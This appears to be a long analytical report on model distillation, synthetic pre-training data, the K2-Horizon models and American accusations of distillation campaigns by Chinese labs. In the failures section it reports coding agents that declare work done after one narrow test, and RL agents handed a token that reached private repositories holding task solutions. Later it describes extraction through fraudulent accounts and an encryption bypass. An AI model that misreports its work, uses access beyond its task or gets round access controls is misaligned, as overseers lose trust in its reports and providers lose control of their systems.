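| = 55 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Almost the whole penalty falls on the mistake. The wrong final answer receives none because it follows from the line before, a pattern Thinking Machines Lab also saw in a real example. Reinforcement learning with an answer checker would have given the whole attempt one failing score, without showing where it went wrong.

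If the student's only alternative at the second step were "20", with probability 0.60 against the teacher's 0.99, that token would score +0.50. The student's average score at this step would then be 0.40 × (−3.69) + 0.60 × 0.50, or about −1.18. The negative of this average is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which training aims to reduce to zero.

The developer needs a teacher model that can assign probabilities to each token of text it did not write. This requires either the teacher's weights or a service that returns these probabilities. The simplest version of the method uses one probability per token. Other versions compare several likely tokens at each position, and *SWE-OPD* (2026) keeps only the scores for those tokens because a coding session can exceed 128,000 tokens. The standard method also assumes that the teacher and the developer's model share a vocabulary, which is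 a problem for developers who have added Arabic tokens to a model, as Inception did with Jais. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) extends the method to teachers with different vocabularies.

On-policy distillation is cheap because the teacher only reads, while the smaller student does the slow work of writing. Thinking Machines Lab reproduced these results from Alibaba's report on Qwen3:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
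|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Or then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

In its own test, the company started with an 8-billion-parameter student that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning. About 77,000 problems' worth of on-policy distillation raised the score to 70%. The company estimated that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning instead would have taken 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether creating the examples is counted. It based that estimate on extending a trend line to two million examples and did not do the actual run. The on-policy stage used about 1.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or five days on a single H200. A developer with thousands of chips could have used any of these methods, but on-policy distillation takes so little compute that an inexperienced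 team can make many failed attempts.

In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores only what the student writes, so the student can't earn a good score for a method it never tries. This training mostly strengthens abilities the student already shows occasionally, so developers usually fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers first to introduce new ones.

A stronger teacher model can also fail to improve its student. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) gave a small Qwen3 base model two teachers of broadly similar ability. The student learned more from the teacher whose likely next tokens initially overlapped more with its own. In another test, a 7-billion-parameter teacher barely improved a 1.5-billion-parameter student from the same training pipeline, even though the teacher had higher scores. The same teacher helped much more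 after extra reinforcement learning had taught it something new. Some failing runs recovered when the student first trained on the teacher's written answers.

Long attempts are harder to score. In the same experiments, the scores became less reliable deeper into an answer. *Knowing When to Teach* (2026) tested whether a teacher could take over a student's unfinished reasoning and still reach the right answer, and the teacher succeeded less often as the student's part grew longer. This seriously limits the training of agents, whose sessions are very long. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) uses much shorter attempts, in which the student continues ordinary training text for at most 512 tokens.

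### Setting problems and marking answers

A teacher can also contribute to reinforcement learning without providing solutions, by writing problems, rating their difficulty or grading the student's attempts. The developer needs only the teacher's text output. The teacher's share of the compute is usually small, but the student has to attempt every problem many times.

Models can write useful training questions and rate problems by difficulty. In the OpenThoughts experiments, a student trained on the best set of model-written mathematics questions averaged 58.8 on mathematics tests, compared with 58.5 for the best human-written set. Difficulty ratings from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, also tracked the performance of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, which correctly answered over 75% of the problems rated easiest and under 57% of those rated hardest. The OpenThoughts students learned from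 written solutions, so their scores do not show how well model-written questions would work in reinforcement learning.

Using a model to grade answers is riskier. How persuasive an answer sounds might sway a model but has no effect on a program that runs tests, and reinforcement learning will teach the model being trained to exploit whatever the grader rewards by mistake. Developers therefore prefer problems with checkable answers and use a model's judgement for the rest.

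The student model can learn from the teacher which problems are worth practising and what a good answer looks like, but it does not learn the teacher's methods and has to discover them itself. Some developers therefore combine feedback from a checker, which marks the result, with feedback from a teacher, which scores the tokens.

### Choosing a teacher

The strongest model available is often the wrong teacher for a small student. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long, reflective solutions with short ones, and solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives the difference in the student's average score across five tests.

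| Student | Long solutions minus short | Large teacher minus small |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +13.7 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +3.8 | +4.3 |

The smallest students did better with simple material, while those with 7 billion parameters or more did better with the stronger teacher. A 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 when trained on one long solution for every four short ones, compared with 40.3 on long solutions alone and 43.4 on short ones alone.

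Busbridge and colleagues found the same effect in pre-training, where improving the teacher eventually made the student worse. An earlier paper, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), had looked for a rule that gives the best teacher size for each student size. Busbridge and colleagues showed that the effect depends on how well each model can learn, which depends on how much training the teacher has had as well as on model size.

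A weaker model can be the better teacher for a 7-billion-parameter student. DeepSeek-R1 beat QwQ-32B by 9 points on a coding test and 23 on a science test, but Guha and colleagues got better students by training on QwQ's outputs for all three kinds of question. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) also found that teachers with 235 and 671 billion parameters often produced worse students than QwQ did, and that no simple rule about size or model family predicted the best pairing.

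One likely reason is that a strong model skips steps that a weaker one needs. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) tested this with two equally accurate teachers, one of which had learned to keep its reasoning short. The student scored 56.88% with the terse teacher and 58.96% with the other. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes checking this directly by showing the student part of a correct solution and measuring how often it can finish the rest.

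These results should concern a developer training a student with hundreds of billions of parameters less than one building a model for phones. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the capacity gap is not always a problem, and that the benefits of a stronger teacher can outweigh it. It recommends first checking that distillation improves the student at all, then choosing the better teacher if it is much better than the other candidates.

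A trial with a small student takes little compute. If each answer averages 10,000 tokens, training a 7-billion-parameter student for one pass over 31,600 examples takes about nine hours on one H200. But the best teacher for a small student may not be the best for a large one, so the last comparison of teachers should use a student close to the final model's size.

### Whether a student can pass its teacher

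If training rewards the student only for agreeing with the teacher, the best possible student by that measure is an exact copy, including the teacher's mistakes. In the formula from Busbridge and colleagues, the student's loss approaches the teacher's as the student grows and trains on more text. Real students are imperfect copies, and a few in their experiments slightly outperformed their teachers, but the method does not train students to do so.

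*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) found a pattern that fits this argument in student models with under a billion parameters. Two teachers scored 88.6 and 68.8 for their summaries, and their students scored 75.1 and 56.9, respectively. The weaker teacher's student was no better than before training. But both students scored well below their teachers, so their small size may have limited them more than any ceiling set by their teachers.

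The argument depends on the teacher's ordinary answers being the only source of information, but a checker that identifies correct solutions provides more. If a teacher solves a hard problem in one of ten attempts on average, sixteen attempts will include at least one success about 81% of the time. A developer that keeps only the successes gets solutions far better than the teacher's usual work. IFM went further for K2-Horizon by using a second model with access to the hidden tests to steer the teacher away from submitting flawed work.

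Voting can help even without a checker. If a teacher is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers will be right about 84% of the time. Guha and colleagues tried this on classifying US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither. DeepSeek-R1 labelled 2,000 opinions five times each, and they kept only the answers that agreed with the majority. R1 was 73.9% accurate, while the 7-billion-parameter student trained on the filtered answers reached 81.9%. Filtering with experts' labels instead raised the student's accuracy only to 82.8%. Voting would not have fixed an error that R1 made every time.

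In their main experiments on mathematics, code and science, however, the same team found no significant benefit from removing doubtful answers. The student, OpenThinker3-7B, averaged 55.3 across twelve tests, well below its teacher's 64.2, so the teacher's mistakes were probably not yet limiting its performance. Filtering should matter more as a student approaches its teacher's level, which is a fast follower's goal.

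Several teachers can also produce a student better than any of them. In *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues made specialists in mathematics and coding by applying reinforcement learning to copies of one 4-billion-parameter model, then distilled them back into the original. Ordinary on-policy distillation did not produce a model that beat every specialist. Their modified version did, because it aims past the teacher:

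ln P(target) = ln P(teacher) + (λ − 1) × [ln P(teacher) − ln P(reference)]

The reference is the original model, and the resulting probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Suppose reinforcement learning raised the probability of a good step from 0.50 to 0.80, with only one alternative step available. With λ at 1.5, the student's target probability for the good step is 0.89. In effect, the method pushes the student further in the direction that reinforcement learning moved the specialist. The specialists were the same size as the student and got their new skills from reinforcement learning, so the result does not show that a small model can overtake a much larger one.

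A model can act as its own teacher if it is given extra information, such as a hint or a correct answer. It is then trained to respond without that information as it would with it. According to *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), Cursor trained Composer 2.5 this way. The method is limited by how well the model performs with the extra information.

Reinforcement learning after distillation is the most general way for a student model to surpass its teacher, because the reward comes from the task. The Chinese company Skywork applied it to DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student of R1, which raised the student's average score in Guha and colleagues' tests from 42.9 to 51.6. That was still far below the 65.3 scored by R1, its much larger teacher. Starting from a distilled student also gives reinforcement learning more early successes to learn from.

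The order of distillation and reinforcement learning matters. Li, Zuo and colleagues took a model that reinforcement learning had improved and trained it on the outputs of its own earlier version, which erased the gains almost exactly. Using a larger teacher from the same family had the same effect, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student. A team that adds another round of distillation because its teacher scores higher on a benchmark could lose weeks of work.

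The teacher's ability therefore limits the student most where answers are hard to check, as with policy advice or deciding which experiment to run next. It also limits the student on facts that the teacher doesn't know and that are missing from the student's other training data. In mathematics and programming, a developer with good tests and plenty of compute can use reinforcement learning to train a student that surpasses its teacher. By then the teacher may be months old, and the frontier labs can use the same methods on stronger models of their own.

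## Training a base model of one's own on synthetic data: K2-Horizon

Teacher models can also write much of the text for a student's pre-training. The developer then starts from random weights instead of another company's. IFM did this with its six K2-Horizon models, released in November 2026. Their technical report, *K2-Horizon*, covers the data, the training runs and the failures.

### From Qwen to K2-Horizon

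K2 Think depended on Alibaba's Qwen, but in December 2025 IFM published a base of its own, K2-V2, under the name of its open-source project LLM360. K2-V2 has 70 billion parameters and is dense, meaning that it uses all of them for every token. After pre-training it went through four rounds of mid-training, in which a model still predicts the next token but on longer and more carefully chosen text, here including step-by-step reasoning. LLM360's *K2-V2-Instruct*, the model's download page, gives the scores after each round:

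| Test | Pre-trained | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.0 | 17.6 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 46.9 | 1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 26.3 | 31.3 | 27.8 | 43.9 | 55.1 | 34.9 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.3 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 86.1 |

K2-V2 solved no contest problems before mid-training and about half of them afterward. It barely improved on general knowledge, where it remained 11 points behind an Alibaba model of similar size that was more than a year older. K2 Think had the same weakness, and building a new base model did not fix it.

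In January 2026 IFM, G42 and the American chip company Cerebras rebuilt K2 Think on top of K2-V2. MBZUAI (2026) announced the result, K2 Think V2, as a "fully sovereign system end-to-end" with a "Truly Independent Data Pipeline". Whether the system is fully sovereign depends on what "sovereign" means. The claim of an independent data pipeline is hard to reconcile with K2-V2's fine-tuning dataset, because OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B generated most of the answers in it.

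K2-Horizon followed ten months later. IFM trained four of the six models on the same 22 trillion tokens. It started training the 375-billion-parameter flagship before all the data was ready. After 7 trillion tokens, it changed the data mix for the remaining 8 trillion so that the proportions over the whole run roughly matched those used for the other models.

### What the training cost

The flagship has 23.6 billion active parameters and saw 15.1 trillion tokens in pre-training, so the usual formula gives

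6 × (23.6 × 10⁹) × (15.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The same calculation for all six models, with chip-days that assume an H200 running at 40% of its theoretical speed, gives:

| Model | Active parameters | Pre-training tokens | FLOP | H200 chip-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 0.9 billion | 5.0 trillion | 2.7 × 10²² | 800 |
| 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 21.9 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 14,000 |
| 7B | 6.9 billion | 21.9 trillion | 9.1 × 10²³ | 26,000 |
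| 36B (mixture of experts) | 4.7 billion | 21.9 trillion | 6.1 × 10²³ | 18,000 |
| 32B (dense) | 32.2 billion | 21.9 trillion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 123,000 |
| 375B (mixture of experts) | 23.6 billion | 15.1 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 62,000 |

The 32B took more compute to train than any other model in the family, and twice as much as the flagship. It uses all 32 billion parameters for every token, and it was trained on 45% more tokens than the flagship. The 36B mixture-of-experts model needed about a seventh as much compute as the 32B and scored within a few points of it on most tests. A developer with plenty of chips can train either design, but the comparison shows how much compute a good choice of architecture saves.

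Pre-training the flagship on a thousand H200s would take about two months, and pre-training all six models would take about eight. These estimates are probably too low, because mixture-of-experts models often run at less than 40% efficiency.

Mid-training added about 1.9 trillion tokens to the flagship's total, or another 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP by the formula. The true figure is higher because the formula leaves out the work of comparing each token with all the tokens before it. This work grows with the length of the document, and some mid-training documents run to 512,000 tokens. It adds about 13% to the formula's figure for the 8,000-token passages that IFM used in pre-training, and would add about eight times the formula's figure for a single document of 512,000 tokens.

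Long documents also help explain why the flagship's post-training took 13.3 days. Reinforcement learning took 4.7 days, with separate copies of the model training in parallel on different kinds of task. Fine-tuning then took 8.6 days for 330 billion tokens, about 2% as many as in pre-training. The 7B model's post-training took slightly longer, at 14.1 days.

### Who wrote the training text

About 45% of the 22 trillion tokens, or 10 trillion, came out of IFM's own pipelines for generating text with other developers' models. The main contributions, by teacher, were:

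| Stage | Teacher | Text | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Qwen3-32B (Alibaba) | Solutions to mathematics problems | 0.8 trillion |
| Pre-training | GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI) | More solutions, and Qwen's solutions rewritten as dialogues and study guides | 2.5 trillion |
| Pre- and mid-training | GPT-OSS-120B | Programming tasks and solutions | 2.4 trillion |
| Pre-training | GPT-OSS-120B | Plans, arguments, lessons and analyses based on web documents | 3.2 trillion |
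| Mid-training | Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | Sessions of a coding agent at work | 0.07 trillion |
| Fine-tuning | Mainly Kimi K3 (Moonshot) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Agent tasks and sessions | 0.33 trillion for the flagship |

GPT-OSS-120B therefore wrote roughly 8 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Qwen3-32B did. The part of the corpus that IFM counted as web text also includes text written by models. It contains large public datasets from Nvidia, and about three quarters of the tokens IFM kept from them are rephrasings, translations and question-and-answer pairs that models made from web pages.

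The first difficulty in generating text on this scale is repetition, because a model that gets the same request a million times produces a million similar answers. For its programming tasks, IFM put a different combination of ingredients into every prompt: one of 1,304 known algorithms, a snippet of real code, and random settings for difficulty, subject and style. This produced 259 million tasks, and IFM removed a phrase wishing the solver good luck from the end of 73% of them. For the 3.2 trillion tokens of plans and arguments, it retrieved eight web documents on each question and had the teacher base its text on them. IFM then tested for repetition by compressing the results, since repetitive text compresses better. An early version compressed far too well, but the final one compressed almost like natural text.

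The mathematics problems were less varied. Programs had generated over 80% of them from templates. IFM looked at the problems with the longest solutions, expecting them to be the hardest, and found that most involved testing whether a large number was prime or finding its factors.

IFM did not check most of this text for correctness. It reasoned that a document contains thousands of small lessons, one per token, and that a solution with a wrong answer still has many good steps that would be lost by discarding the whole document. This argument is sensible for scattered mistakes but weaker for mistakes the teacher model makes every time, because the student model will see them repeatedly and learn them as facts.

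IFM used more web text because its scaling formulas predicted that this would work better in a large model, although it had done worse in small trials. On models with 1.5 billion parameters, the mix with the most instruction-style data averaged 40.5 over 13 tests, and the one with the most web text averaged 36.6. For a 31-billion-parameter model, the formulas predicted 55.1 for the instruction-heavy mix and 57.4 for the web-heavy one. This prediction extrapolated 20 times beyond the largest model it was based on and 340 times beyond the longest run. IFM trained only the predicted winner at full size, so nobody knows whether the prediction was right.

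Building its own base model also let IFM plan for Arabic from the start. About a quarter of the text it used to build the vocabulary was Arabic, so it did not need to add Arabic tokens to a finished model, as Inception had done with Llama 2. IFM also had about 500 billion tokens of Arabic text available, much of it from the corpus used for the original Jais models.

### What the data cost to generate

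GPT-OSS-120B has about 5 billion active parameters, so generating its 8 trillion tokens took roughly 8 × 10²² FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Qwen3-32B generated a tenth as many tokens, but it is dense, so all 32 billion of its parameters are active and its share was about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The total is 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6% of the compute used to pre-train the flagship.

That estimate is a minimum because it leaves out the eight documents the teacher model processed for each question and the reasoning that IFM discarded. Including them could easily double it. Chips also run much less efficiently when generating text than when training a model. At 10% of theoretical speed instead of 40%, even the minimum would take about 15,000 chip-days, a quarter of what the flagship's pre-training took. IFM could spread that compute over six models, and anyone else can now download much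 of the text for free.

The compute required also explains why IFM used its strongest teachers only in the last stage. Generating the same 9 trillion tokens with Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, would have taken about 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly as much as pre-training the flagship. IFM instead generated most of the text with a teacher that took less compute to run.

That last stage made a large difference. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests agents working at a computer's command line, the flagship scored 37.8% after mid-training. Reinforcement learning raised this to 46.1%, and fine-tuning, mainly on output from Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, raised it to 70.2%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning, which included no tasks of this kind, whereas the fine-tuning data included sessions in the test's format. Even so, much of the finished model's usefulness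 as an agent came from these two Chinese models, which were only months old.

IFM put so much reasoning into pre-training because it hoped that a base model with a wider range of abilities would give reinforcement learning more to build on, and it cited Yue and colleagues' work on pass@k. The results of reinforcement learning gave this idea some support. In training on office tasks, the share of tasks the model solved on a single attempt rose from 73.3% to 89.3%, and the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 90.7% to 98.1%. Most of the improvement was in reliability, but the model also learned to solve some tasks it had never solved before.

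### Getting more out of a teacher

Coding agents often fail at the end of a task, when they fix the obvious symptom, run one narrow test and report that the job is done. IFM addressed this with an advisor, a second model that can see the reference solution and the hidden tests but cannot edit the code.

When the agent proposes to finish, the advisor reviews its message as a draft. IFM could also have the advisor check the work at regular intervals. If the work is sound, the draft goes through. Otherwise, the advisor writes a short hint, such as a doubt about a case the agent has not yet run, and the agent must rewrite its message with the hint as the opening of its own reasoning. The agent cannot finish on that turn, so it has to do more work. The advisor may use the hidden tests to decide what to hint at, but everything in the hint must rest on evidence the agent could already see. The training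 data leaves out the rejected draft and the advisor's notes, so the agent appears to have reconsidered on its own.

IFM tried this on 168,990 tasks. The agent solved 91,466 (54.1%) alone. IFM then reran the failures with the advisor, which led to 31,954 more solutions and raised the share solved to 73.0%. The gain was largest on one set of difficult command-line tasks, where the share rose from 30.5% to 66.9%, and smallest on science problems, most of which the agent had already solved alone.

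Retrying without the advisor would also have produced some of those 31,954 solutions, and IFM did not present the figures as a fair comparison of the two. This hardly matters for collecting training data, because any correct solution is useful. It matters more for what the student learns, because the hints come from a model that has the answer, and after training the student has to produce the same doubts without that model's help.

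### What went wrong

Several of the worst problems came from details that were the same in every example. In all 2.3 million coding sessions that Qwen3.5 produced, the project was in a folder called /workspace, so K2-Horizon learned to assume it always would be. When a test put the project elsewhere without giving the location, the model kept looking for /workspace, used twice as many commands and passed 40% less often. IFM varied the folder in the last round of mid-training and added a step in which the agent checks where it is. An inexperienced team could easily have mistaken the low scores for weak programming ability and ordered more programming data.

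Other faults came from the teacher models. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash often referred to a "desired oververbosity" setting that nobody had given them. In one sample of IFM's data, 9.2% of examples contained such a reference. A student trained on them would learn to follow instructions that its user never wrote.

Many of the teachers also called themselves Claude or ChatGPT in their reasoning. Their developers may have trained them on those models' outputs, though the teachers could also have learned the names from the many such transcripts on the web. If the developers did train them this way, K2-Horizon is a product of indirect distillation, in which a teacher passes on what it learned from a third model. IFM now rejects examples in which the model gives the wrong name, which stops K2-Horizon from calling itself Claude but cannot remove anything else the teachers learned from the same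 source.

Loops were harder to catch. One agent whose terminal had frozen sent the same command 819 times, but it worded its reasoning differently each time, so every check on its individual messages passed. IFM found the problem only by checking whether the agent's screen ever changed.

Filtering out loops did not teach the model what to do instead. After mid-training, the flagship got stuck in 12.9% of its Terminal-Bench attempts, repeatedly interrupting or killing programs, and reinforcement learning barely reduced this. IFM found 446 moments in the terminal sessions from the last round of mid-training when the screen had not changed, and the agent did not simply wait in any of them. Agents in the fine-tuning sessions waited 70% of the time, and the loops almost disappeared after fine-tuning.

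Some mistakes were unrelated to the teachers. Early training data included calls to tools that the examples had not declared, and the resulting model often invented tools. During reinforcement learning, IFM gave its agents a GitHub access token without realizing that it also gave access to IFM's private repositories, where the agents could find the solutions to their tasks.

The flagship's pre-training run was also much less stable than most of the others. IFM usually responded to a loss spike by restarting from the latest checkpoint, but in 40 cases it had to go back further. The worst stretch began near step 199,500 of the first phase, when the loss jumped from about 0.9 to 18. Restarts from the same checkpoint kept failing at almost exactly the same step until engineers went back 3,500 steps. The run failed again a little further on, and restarted from one checkpoint more than forty times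 before another, deeper rollback worked. IFM had deliberately set no limit on automatic restarts because it used repeated failure at one step as the signal for a person to intervene.

These failures wasted little compute. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens, which a thousand H200s could repeat in about 14 hours. A Gulf developer with more chips would lose even less time. It would still need engineers who can tell when restarting has stopped being useful, and people who read the training data closely enough to notice, for example, that every project is in the same folder.

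### What "from scratch" and "sovereign" mean

K2-Horizon started from random parameters, so its weights are IFM's own in a way that K2 Think's were not. IFM has published 380 checkpoints and training logs to show how the weights developed. But a developer can own a model's weights without owning the data, recipe or hardware used to produce them, and announcements of "sovereign" models tend to conflate the four.

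South Korea has had to turn such distinctions into rules. In August 2025 its Ministry of Science and ICT chose five teams to build a national AI model with government support, and planned to eliminate some of them in later rounds. The teams had to develop their own models instead of fine-tuning foreign ones.

In January 2026 the head of a rival startup alleged that one entry, Upstage's Solar Open, was derived from a model by the Chinese lab Zhipu. The evidence was that a small group of parameters, which rescale the values inside the network, looked almost the same in both models. Those parameters usually start at the same value in every model and change little, so they look alike even in unrelated models. Upstage publicly showed its training logs and checkpoints, and its accuser apologised. Anyone who claims a model is independent should keep such records, and IFM has already published its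 own.

Naver Cloud's case was harder because nobody disputed the facts. Its model processed images with a component from Alibaba's Qwen, including the trained weights. Naver argued that this was a standard part and that the core language model was its own work. The ministry disagreed, holding that teams could borrow a published design but had to train the weights themselves. It eliminated Naver that month, although Naver's scores were high enough to go through.

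K2-Horizon would pass that test, which covers only weights, because IFM trained all of them itself, though it borrowed published designs from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Naver's reuse of one component for images is disqualifying under the test, yet IFM arguably took more from foreign models. Other developers' models generated nearly half of K2-Horizon's pre-training text and most of the examples that made it a good agent.

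There are still good reasons to apply the rule to weights rather than training text. Outsiders can check weights against logs and checkpoints, while a ban on model-written text would be almost impossible to enforce because so much of the web now consists of it. Training from random parameters also shows that a team can do the hardest part of the work, which is presumably what the South Korean government wanted to pay for.

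A developer that is cut off also keeps the synthetic data it already has, because OpenAI and Alibaba cannot take back text that their models have written, any more than they can take back downloaded weights. But it still depends on others for its next model, which will need better teacher models. If Moonshot and DeepSeek stopped releasing weights, IFM could still train another K2 with its own data and code, but it would lose its main source of improvement in agent tasks.

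The recipe is probably the most valuable thing IFM gained. Its staff have now chosen a data mix, recovered a failing training run and traced a bad score to a folder name, and they can repeat the process with different teacher models. Because IFM published the data, the code and many of its mistakes, other developers can learn part of what it learned without paying for the same training runs.

IFM has the least control over its hardware. It trained K2-Horizon on Nvidia chips, ran the practice environments for reinforcement learning in Amazon's cloud, and copied finished checkpoints to Amazon's storage service. The US government could delay IFM's next model by denying it chips, no matter how much of the work on K2-Horizon IFM did itself.

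## Closed frontier models as teachers: permission, accusations and disputed value

K2-Horizon's main teachers were open-weight models, which IFM could run without anyone's permission. The strongest models are closed, so developers can use Claude, GPT and Gemini only as paid services, and the companies that sell them forbid customers from training competing models on the answers. American companies and officials accuse several Chinese labs of doing this on a large scale. A Gulf developer that follows the rules will want to know how much it loses by doing so.

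### What a paying customer may do

Customers can put a closed model's answers in their own products, reports and software, and OpenAI assigns them whatever rights it has in the text. But OpenAI bars customers from using outputs to develop models that compete with its own. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit using Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model without its approval, and Google has a similar rule for Gemini.

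These bans are several years old. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open Olmo models, recalls in the February 2026 Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that American academics and small developers used to worry about the bans. The worry faded in 2024, and Lambert knew of no action against any smaller model builder.

OpenAI's business terms have exempted classifiers that a customer keeps to itself, such as a model that sorts documents, from the ban on using outputs to build competing models. A general assistant or a coding agent, which is what a fast follower wants to build, clearly competes. The ban also applies when a closed model only grades the student's attempts, because the grades are outputs too. Anthropic's wording may also forbid using Claude to write the training software, so a careful developer would ask for written consent. OpenAI introduced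 its own distillation service in 2024, but the student was one of OpenAI's smaller models and stayed on OpenAI's servers.

Chinese developers also face restrictions on access. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI does not serve China either. Companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia can open accounts in their own names.

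The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, judges distillation mainly by whether it is authorised. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026, accepts distillation as a standard technique but objects to systematic extraction through deception or by getting around access controls. A Gulf company that trained a rival model on answers it had bought openly would fall somewhere in between. It would not have misrepresented its identity, but it would have broken its contract and could put its supply of American chips at risk.

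### The accusations

American companies and officials made six main accusations between February and September 2026:

| Month | Accuser | Accused | Claimed scale | Target | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges | reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | request data traced to specific researchers |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot | over 3.4 million exchanges | agents, coding, data analysis, vision | request data matching senior staff's public profiles |
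| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges | coding agents, tool use | request data and infrastructure, plus timing that fitted its product plans |
| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | over 28.8 million exchanges | software engineering, agentic reasoning | operators it tied to Alibaba and its Qwen lab |
| July | White House | Moonshot | none given | Claude Fable | none given |
| September | OpenAI | Moonshot | 16,000 requests | hidden reasoning | a link to people associated with Moonshot |

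The February accusations together covered more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude score answers against a list of criteria, as a grader does in reinforcement learning. Others asked for harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic caught MiniMax while MiniMax was still collecting data for an unreleased model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

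The campaign Anthropic alleged against Alibaba was larger than those three combined. Anthropic made the accusation in a letter of 10 June to the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee. According to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters story on AsiaOne, the campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts. It averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, the skills that companies pay most for.

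Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* pointed out that he did not explain how the government reached that conclusion. That week, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman considered it too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

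By 30 September OpenAI had accused people linked to Moonshot of leading a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which the models write before answering and OpenAI does not show to customers. Downing (2026), in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reported 16,000 extraction requests from 4,000 accounts and said OpenAI had been disrupting the campaign since July. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reported that OpenAI attributed only parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot and offered no hard evidence for that link.

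In an advisory on 8 September, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI named StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) alongside the four companies in the table. According to MeriTalk's summary, the agencies described billions of tokens taken from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok across millions of interactions since at least late 2024.

### The denials and the missing evidence

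China's Ministry of Commerce answered the Kimi K3 accusation on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), it said the American claims had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard. It argued that Chinese models had followed American ones too quickly for distillation to explain them, and that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, though it named none. Moonshot did not reply to CyberScoop before publication, and Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters.

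Every count in the table comes from the accuser. The logs are private, so outsiders can't check how many accounts belonged to one operator or who that operator was. SCSP, which wants stronger action against China, labels the figures unverified allegations. Its headline total of 44.8 million exchanges is the sum of Anthropic's rounded February figure and Anthropic's June figure.

Anthropic's February account is the most specific, because Anthropic gave a separate basis for each lab and said that other companies saw the same actors. This makes large-scale querying by those labs fairly credible. The White House claim about Fable is much weaker. It came with no evidence, and the timing makes it less likely, since a US export order had led Anthropic to switch Fable off worldwide for 19 of the 34 days before K3's launch. Lambert judged in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift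 it gives* that Fable probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. A late contribution from Fable is still possible, because fine-tuning can take only days, as it did for K2-Horizon's flagship. Moonshot could also have learned from older Claude models, to which the timing objection does not apply.

### How much the outputs helped

If each exchange ran to between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens, as Interconnects assumed, Moonshot's and MiniMax's exchanges would together total roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens, and Alibaba's 290 to 720 billion. K2-Horizon's flagship used 330 billion tokens for fine-tuning, so quantities like these could supply that entire stage.

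The assumed length of each exchange matters a lot, though. The agencies' "billions of tokens" across "millions of interactions" could mean only about a thousand tokens per interaction. At that length, Moonshot and MiniMax together would have collected about 16 billion tokens, slightly less than the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would amount to little data on any assumption, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect.

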